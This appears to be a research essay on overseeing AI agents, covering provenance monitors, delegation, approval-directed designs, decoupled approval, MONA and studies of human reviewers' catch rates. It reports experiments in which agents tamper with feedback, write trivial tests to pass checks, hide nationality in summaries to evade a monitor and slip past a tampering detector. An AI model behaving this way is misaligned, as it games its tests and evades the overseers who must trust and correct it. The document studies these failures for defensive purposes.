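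Some combinations of actions can't be reduced to a count. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can't see what is wrong without knowing where the file's contents came from.

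Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks the origins of every file. It treats each new file the agent writes as possibly containing material from everything the agent used to make it. Before a consequential action, the monitor returns a verdict of "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", so that missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of safety. The reviewer sees the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a sentence stating their combined effect, with links to the evidence. In tests without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would have received no warning about roughly one in ten. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

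### The gaps in current authorisation systems

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. Each rating applies only within the mechanism's claimed scope. For example, they rated a sandbox "complete" for controlling access to the computer it runs on, although it can't check whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

| Requirement | Best rating of any mechanism | What is still missing |
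|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a human | Substantial | Tracing across several organisations |
| State explicitly what the human delegated | Substantial | A shared way to express a task's purpose |
| Narrow authority each time an agent passes it on | Complete, in narrow scope | Proof that a recipient elsewhere can check |
| Limit what accumulates over a task | Partial | Any limit tied to the original task |
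| End authority when the task ends or changes | Substantial | Expiry that follows the task, not the clock |
| Check every call while the agent runs | Complete, in narrow scope | A standard place and method for the check |
| Keep records that nobody can quietly alter | Substantial | Matching records across organisations |

The limit on accumulation is the only requirement on which the review rated no mechanism higher than "partial". It also gave a rating of "none" on this requirement to three typical ways of deploying agents, including Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform. These ratings are judgements about one collection of papers, and two of the authors initially disagreed on nine of the 70.

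The review defines this requirement in terms of information. An agent that may read a person's calendar, email and location can infer a relationship that none of the three would reveal by itself. The two copies pose the same problem with deletions instead of facts, and designs such as Agenra show that software can solve it when it can count the effects. Information is much harder to limit, because software can track which documents contributed to an answer but not everything a reader could infer from it. Accumulated effects can therefore be limited in some cases, but a firm buying an ordinary agent platform probably shouldn't assume that the platform does this.

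In practice, organisations are also less able to trace actions to people than the table suggests. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

### When one agent instructs another

On larger tasks, a main agent, often called an orchestrator, divides the work among sub-agents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that an orchestrating Claude acts as the operator or user for its sub-agents, roles normally filled by a business or a person, and that what the sub-agents send back counts as information, not instructions. This gives the orchestrator some protection if a sub-agent is misled. A sub-agent has much less protection if the orchestrator is misled, because the orchestrator's instructions have the same standing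 as a human's.

If the orchestrator writes "the manager has approved deleting the backups", the sub-agent cannot tell from that sentence whether she did, which backups she meant or whether her approval has expired. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. The second agent is then a confused deputy, even if no attacker is involved. Developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

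Existing delegation standards only partly address this. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), they can record who acted for whom, but they do not narrow authority at each step, restrict combinations of permitted operations or account for what an agent has already done. Surapani and colleagues describe how a collaborating agent in Bedrock Agents runs with permissions granted to a general role rather than a reduced share of the authority the user delegated.

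A safer system would pass on the approval itself, with its digest and expiry, so that the sub-agent's harness could check it against the exact action. It could also restrict how agents delegate authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists restrictions such as conditions on use, a limit on how many times agents may delegate the authority, and a requirement that several people agree. For example, the storage firm could let the orchestrator delegate deletion rights once, only for files in its European archive, and only after two of three managers had approved.

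Those restrictions would still not protect the customer records if the orchestrator told one sub-agent to delete copy A and another to delete copy B. Each sub-agent would have valid authority for one deletion, and a monitor attached to either would detect only that sub-agent's deletion. A monitor that read every agent's context could detect both, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms. If both sub-agents had to use the same single-use permission, held at the storage service, the second deletion would be blocked whichever of them requested it.

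## Agents designed to choose the action a human would approve

A permission prompt appears only after an agent has chosen an action, and if a human refuses, the storage agent can propose another way to cut the bill. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which uses approval to choose the action in the first place. It predicts how a human overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating, rather than aiming at a lower bill.

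### Christiano's rule

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Let *R(a)* be the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give action *a* if he considered it at length. Let E stand for Arthur's expectation, an average over everything Arthur thinks possible, weighted by how likely it is. Arthur chooses

*a\** = the action *a* that maximises E[*R(a)*]

A goal-directed agent scores outcomes instead of actions. If *U* measures how well an outcome meets the goal, the agent chooses

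*a\** = the action *a* that maximises E[*U*(outcome of *a*)]

Karnofsky's 2011 program used a version of this second rule, although it only displayed its answer. A storage agent following the rule would favour deleting old backups, because that lowers the bill and *U* doesn't include anything about customer records. Under Christiano's rule, the agent predicts what the manager would say about the deletion if she thought about it for an afternoon. She would probably want to know what the backups contain, so listing their contents should rate higher than deleting them. If the agent predicts her reaction correctly, it will be cautious even though the firm never wrote a limit about customer records.

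The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh does not have to see every action. Christiano later described a version that programmers could write with existing methods. The system carries out most actions immediately but sends a small random share to a human operator, who scores each one between −1 and 1 with help from automated assistants. Training then favours the actions that would score best if the operator reviewed them. This takes far less human time than a prompt before every action, but a firm that wanted someone to be able to refuse a particular deletion would still need prompts.

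Christiano suggests that Hugh reflect for a few hours, because a person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities. Hugh can rate an action well without knowing everything about the world. If Arthur must pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what Arthur knows.

Hugh's ratings must also reflect how bad each mistake would be. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and expects Hugh, the human, to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to a detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur takes the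 detour because its rating is now higher.

### The case for approval over goals

Christiano argues that mistakes in this design tend to cause mild failures. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, behaves half-heartedly and Hugh soon notices. By contrast, an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would change the goal if they found it. Arthur also needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that Hugh would not approve of being killed or deceived. Even a rough model of Hugh should therefore lead Arthur to ask him what to do, which gives Hugh the chance to correct the model.

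The design also makes few decisions permanent. An agent built with the wrong goal might never correct it, whereas Arthur can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change. Arthur also shuts down if Hugh would rate that action highest, even if Arthur predicts that it would be more useful running.

Finally, the overseer can improve along with the agent. Christiano imagines starting with simple agents and simple overseers, then using each generation of agents to help people judge the next. The human may take days to evaluate a decision that the agent made in seconds, and needs only to stay close to the agent's ability.

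These arguments are more convincing when errors are reversible. A half-hearted storage agent can still delete the only copy of the customer records if a superficial overseer would have allowed it. Being able to replace the overseer is also a weakness, because a manipulative candidate would only need to persuade Hugh once.

### The weaker of agent and overseer

Christiano concedes that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decisions, since Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both of them. In chess, an agent trying to win should play moves that are actually good, while an approval-directed agent plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Arthur sees a winning sacrifice that Hugh would call a blunder even after hours of study, Arthur plays something else.

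Arthur is limited by Hugh's ability to judge moves, which may be much greater than his ability to find them. A club player who would never have thought of a sacrifice may recognise its strength once someone shows him the next five moves. Arthur can also work faster than Hugh and consider far more options. But an agent's greater understanding doesn't help an overseer who can't follow its explanation. This probably matters little for the storage firm, because a manager can understand any sensible way to save $10,000 a month. It would matter much more in research or engineering, where people might want an agent precisely because it finds things they can't.

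### Objections to approval-direction

Arthur could still pursue goals while predicting Hugh's ratings. It might run a calculation because the result will make its estimate more accurate, and an agent that values accurate estimates could come to value computing power or information about Hugh. Christiano replies that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed too, so that it runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. The same approach could apply to smaller and smaller decisions, until the program simply executes its next instruction. This describes the inside of a safe system, but developers train neural networks on their outputs and don't choose their internal steps. Christiano also wrote that it was unclear how to analyse a system built from approval-directed parts.

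Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted that a rough model of the human would be safe. As Christiano summarises the objection, a system that learns to predict a person may settle on a generalisation such as "this human approves of actions that maximise expected utility", with its own definition of utility. The system would then be pursuing a goal. If killing the user would maximise that utility, the system might predict approval and do it.

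Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the dispute is about how hard it is for a machine to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. His answer is persuasive for ordinary actions, where a model of human approval has plenty of evidence. It is weaker for an agent that searches a huge range of strange actions for the highest rating, because the search will tend to find actions that the model rates wrongly. Present-day language models would easily predict that people object to being killed, which supports Christiano on this example, but does not show what a system under heavy optimisation would do in less obvious cases.

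The search could exploit errors in Hugh's judgement as well as errors in Arthur's model of it. If Hugh overrates some actions because he misunderstands them, a rule that picks the highest-rated action will pick those more often than chance would. Christiano's main safeguard is a second agent trained to find faults in the first agent's proposals. Hugh consults it and other assistants before giving a score. This could expose a misleading argument, but it would not help if an action threatened Hugh or took over his computer, so that approval was registered before he had consulted anyone. Christiano had earlier proposed using a slightly less intelligent program to filter what Hugh saw, but he dropped the idea because the agents might learn to influence the filter too. He left open how well the scheme would work with agents much more intelligent than their users.

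### Decoupled approval

Later researchers turned parts of this proposal into training methods for reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earn a high score. A system that can alter its own score may learn to do that instead of its task. For example, a storage agent with write access to the ratings file could give itself top marks.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, removed this incentive under certain assumptions. At each step their method draws two actions independently from the agent's current habits. The agent carries out one of them, *a*, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, the query *k*. Training uses only the rating of *k*. If δ(*k*) is the supervisor's true rating and *c* is whatever the executed action *a* has added by tampering, the agent receives

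observed rating = δ(*k*) + *c*

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, tampering is rated 10 and honest work 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, the extra 10 goes to whichever query the supervisor is rating at the time. Because the query *k* is independent of the agent's action *a*, honest queries receive the bonus as often as tampering queries. Honest work is therefore rated one point higher on average, so training favours it.

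Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true value by more than 10 points.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean score on the real task |
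|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval training produced most of the improvement, before decoupling was added. The approval-trained agents considered only the rating of their next action, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks and tampered only when they came across them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level seen in an agent that gained nothing by it. Using the tampering detector gave worse results than using none, although it had caught every episode of tampering by another agent in an earlier check. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

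The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was much better informed than a person's usually would be. The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering raises all ratings equally. An action that raises only its own rating breaks this assumption, which Uesato and colleagues thought too strong for many real settings.

### MONA: foresight from the overseer

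An agent can also get a high reward without altering the feedback, in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. This is called reward hacking, and it is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps that look harmless separately. A storage agent trained to reduce next month's bill might first relabel the backups as "duplicates", because a reviewer is then more likely to let it delete them.

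Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method for this problem whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

reward now + expected rewards later

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast. The agent learns to maximise

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

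where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action later leads to. Relabelling the backups would then earn only what an overseer thinks relabelling is worth, and the smaller bill that follows would add nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues proved, in a simplified causal model, that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation and present rewards but not later ones. It therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that earns reward in a later step. It can still earn more reward by making the present action look better to the overseer than it is.

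They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
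- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the "right" answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this ceiling, and MONA roughly reached it.
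- **Camera and boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted one box in the hole. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then push in both.

In the loan task, the ordinary model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an English applicant with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. The monitor therefore probably didn't teach the model to hide nationality.

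MONA stopped working when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a separate, fixed model read each summary and made a decision, and the success of that decision served as the approval. The agent learned to steer the fixed model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. So an overseer has to judge whether the plan makes sense before its results are known, because approval from outside the agent isn't enough by itself.

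This restriction has a drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. But such an agent can still exceed the overseer's own standard of play. If the approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, assuming perfect training. It can pick a better next step than the expert would, as long as the forecast correctly rates that step as better.

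MONA also does not prevent a trick that fits into one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It removes an incentive to plan ahead from training, but a model with aims from another source might still do so. In 2025 the researchers thought that the systems of the time did not need MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

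In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the overseer is imperfect. Using the original team's published data for the camera task, Heath first confirmed that ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA in none. MONA's agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time, but its approval was calculated from ideal behaviour that was known in advance. Heath replaced this with approval learned from examples. One program estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to hacking, and the difference was used as the reward.

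The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. But the experiment shows that MONA's success in this task depended partly on better approval judgments than any firm could expect from its reviewers.

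### When tired approvals become training data

Christiano's rule relies on what an overseer would say after considering an action at length, whereas a company collecting data from real users records what they clicked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this difference could create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by completed tasks and signs of user disapproval. An alert reviewer might question a plan and withhold approval, while a tired one accepts it because the explanation is fluent. If developers count such approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer less likely to look closely, and the resulting approvals go back into training.

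This can happen without anyone intending it. In the storage firm, a request to "remove 4,000 redundant files" might be approved faster than one that lists three folders whose contents the agent couldn't identify. An agent trained on such answers would learn to write the first kind of request, whether or not the files were redundant. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed product. They cite evidence for parts of it, such as experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and users who prefer and trust models that flatter them.

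Neither technical method would prevent this loop either. Decoupled approval works when a distortion raises every rating equally, but a fluent explanation raises the rating of the action it describes. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a trick for later steps but not the incentive to impress the overseer now. Christiano expects a careless overseer to produce a merely half-hearted agent, but that seems less certain here, because an agent trained on careless approvals could become very good at obtaining them.

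Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users can correct the problem by giving low ratings to agents that make oversight harder, because people tend to prefer the agreeable and confident outputs that weaken their scrutiny. They would train agents on approvals only after checking those approvals against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing. For example, a company could plant known errors in an agent's requests and see whether reviewers catch them. It could also check whether the agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue.

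Another remedy is to use Christiano's random sample. The storage firm could exclude everyday clicks from training and have someone examine 50 requests a month at length, with access to the files. Those 50 ratings would be much closer to the considered judgement his rule requires, but each would cost more, and the firm would have to give up thousands of free approvals from its users.

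## How well human reviewers catch dangerous actions

A manager at the storage firm could have the full list of files, the authority to decide and a working "no" button, and still approve a deletion she would have refused if she had read the request. The control argument's second premise therefore depends on how often real reviewers refuse dangerous actions. The most direct evidence comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code.

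### The test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

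The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a second model to check commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported that the automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated from these by subtraction.

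| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a firm ran a command only when both the check and the tester allowed it, the two would block 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands. Adding the testers to the check would raise the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

This gain is smaller than the testers' own catch rate of 13.6 per cent would suggest. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught only 6. Commands whose danger the model missed may have been harder for people to recognise too. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a check, but they might pay more attention if it left them with fewer prompts, or less if they expected it to catch everything.

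Early in a session, the testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5 per cent, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but people who click "yes" without reading also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached their fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Placing the dangerous prompt at a random point would help to rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether this was done.

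The testers also had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, and wiping a test environment destroys nothing anyone needs. A developer who might lose a live database would probably refuse more often. Some testers may have been unable to recognise the danger. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, calls them developers, and the two groups could differ a lot in how well they read commands. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and a harmful request in real work may look much more routine than these commands did.

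The check's 89 per cent figure should also be read with some caution. Anthropic reports how often the check blocked dangerous commands in this test, but not how often it would have blocked safe ones, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since only about 10 per cent of recent sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. Anthropic also sells the product and published the comparison to justify changing its default. Willison, who has no such interest, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is the better option, but he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

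These doubts probably don't explain the whole gap, because developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the check. A person answering one prompt after another probably gives weak protection, even against plainly dangerous commands. The figure of 13.6 per cent is much less likely to hold in other settings. An engineer examining a single change to a live system could do far better, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

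### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve prompts by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This weakens Anthropic's interpretation considerably, because careful reviewers would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were safe.

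Suppose the storage agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those five and approves the other 99.5 per cent. A reviewer who approves 97 per cent refuses 30 requests, which could include all five dangerous ones or none of them. The firm can't tell which from the approval rate, so it needs the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses.

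| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous requests caught, on average | Dangerous requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| The testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| The automated check | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 |

With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent for each request, the reviewer has a 48 per cent chance (0.864⁵) of missing all five dangerous requests. If the reviewer refuses 30 requests, about 29 of them are harmless. The firm would see regular refusals and might conclude that its oversight works. The figure of five is an assumption, and changing it would change how many dangerous requests get through but not the share of them that do.

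Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This is good evidence that people do engage with some requests, but a rejected plan need not have been dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than the developer asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users may reject so many plans because a plan shows most clearly whether the agent has understood what they want. The storage manager, for example, might reject a plan that deletes backups too slowly, then accept a faster one that destroys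 the customer records.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 for severity. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

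These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged as well as on what went wrong. Suppose serious harm occurred in 63 manual sessions and 63 auto mode sessions, and the systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also choose their mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally will use manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

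A grading model may overlook the same kinds of harm as the model that checks actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. It is better evidence that manual approval fails in practice, because serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested occurred in sessions where a person was supposed to prevent it.

### Why reviewers miss dangerous requests

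In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness needed to step in. An employee who sorted the storage firm's backups by hand would have known which department owned each one. After a year of approving an agent's choices, she may have forgotten, and a new employee may never have learned. Yet the firm relies on them to catch the agent's mistakes in unusual cases.

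Reviewers can lose track of a task much faster than they lose a skill. Mitchell and colleagues call this a loss of situation awareness, the perception and understanding of the facts that matter at the moment. Situation awareness declines when people stop doing a task and only watch it. At prompt 60, an agent may ask to delete a folder, and whether that is safe may depend on where the agent moved some files at prompt 12. An employee who moved the files herself would probably remember where they went, but one who only clicked "yes" to the move probably wouldn't.

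People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. The tendency is stronger when they see the suggestion before forming their own view, and a permission prompt always shows the agent's choice first. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6 per cent noticed.

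Dangerous requests are also hard to catch because they are rare. In the storage example, a reviewer who answers "yes" without reading is correct 995 times in 1,000, so she comes to think from daily experience that reading makes no difference. Missing a dangerous request may not change her mind if the damage is discovered a month later or the firm never traces it to her approval.

People catch bad requests much more reliably when the requests are common and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the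 task. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might have wanted anyway, and 88 per cent of the participants allowed it. Without that item, they blocked about 68 per cent.

The contrast with Anthropic's 13.6 per cent fits the idea that rarity matters, but Yan's participants also had a much shorter task and had just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Another of her results suggests that rarity is only part of the explanation. For 44 other participants, a model approved eight of the required actions and passed the remaining ten to them, including all seven that went too far. Bad requests made up 70 per cent of the prompts these participants saw, compared with 39 per cent in the first group, yet they blocked only 53.9 per cent of them. They were not noticeably stricter when working alongside an automated check.

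### Supervision in real work

Experiments with invented tasks may understate how careful people are with their own projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied public software projects, where people review proposed code changes before the project accepts them. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

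These reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved and deserved more approvals. Over the same period, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, which fits both explanations. Two other findings favour carelessness, or at least habit. Better agents should have raised everyone's approvals over time, but a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, although better code would also need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

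Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to take more care when approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords or other secrets. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent, which was not reliably lower than the 67 per cent among the others. A deletion or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code, so even a thorough code review can miss it.

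Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to skip close review, with 70 per cent often approving some type of action without it, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems were also more likely than others to approve without close review, for six of the seven types of action. The developers reported their own behaviour, and skipping close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar. Still, a firm can't assume that a warning or safety-critical work will make its reviewers careful.

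Developers who compared the agent's changes line by line were an exception, as they were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive data. Perhaps the comparison gave them something concrete to check, though careful developers may be more likely both to compare changes and to reject these actions.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers with experience of using agents for professional work. They put considerable effort into oversight before the agent started, by setting restrictions, agreeing on a plan and dividing the work into small pieces. Most also reviewed the result. But they rarely watched the agent while it worked, which is when a permission prompt appears. To review the results more quickly, they relied on four shortcuts:

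- **Treating the plan as a record.** If the plan looked right, they assumed the agent had followed it. For example, one developer read the plan and the outcome but didn't care what the agent did in between.
- **Relying on tests.** They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although a test can only detect the faults it covers.
- **Skimming.** They looked over summaries, explanations and lists of changes for anything odd, which can miss small but serious errors.
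- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit".

Reviewers who take the last shortcut trust the agent most where they are least able to judge it. The first shortcut makes the figure on rejected plans less reassuring, because users who have carefully corrected a plan may then assume that the agent's actions need little attention. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone could read. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks in mid-2025. Skipping the live view may have been sensible for those tasks, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that works for hours with access to a firm's only backups.

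Time pressure also affects what an approval means. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task and the time available, and warned against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the storage agent's software learned from 50 quick approvals that its manager "always allows" deletions, it might be making a permanent rule out of approvals she gave because she was tired.

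### Whether people will adapt

One objection is that these problems are temporary. People learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they may also learn when to trust agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the earlier tools were much simpler to oversee. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise steps in a long plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt to them, and that some improvements make oversight harder, citing research in which better reasoning made models more likely to invent false information about their tools.

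The first reply is more convincing. People learn quickly from a useless search result because they notice it within seconds, but approving a bad deletion may have no visible effect for weeks. The second reply is less certain, because more capable agents might also make fewer dangerous requests. But this would not necessarily make reviewers more reliable, since they would see dangerous requests even less often. The available evidence on experience isn't encouraging either. In the public projects that Yu and colleagues studied, experienced reviewers approved more and commented less.

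### Whether better interfaces would be enough

Poor prompts are one reason people approve dangerous actions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, human review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files, and 31 of those 105 involved prompts that told the user too little. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

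Hossain and colleagues tested how much improving the prompts could help. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The most elaborate interface used their monitor, which tracks where files come from.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
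| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
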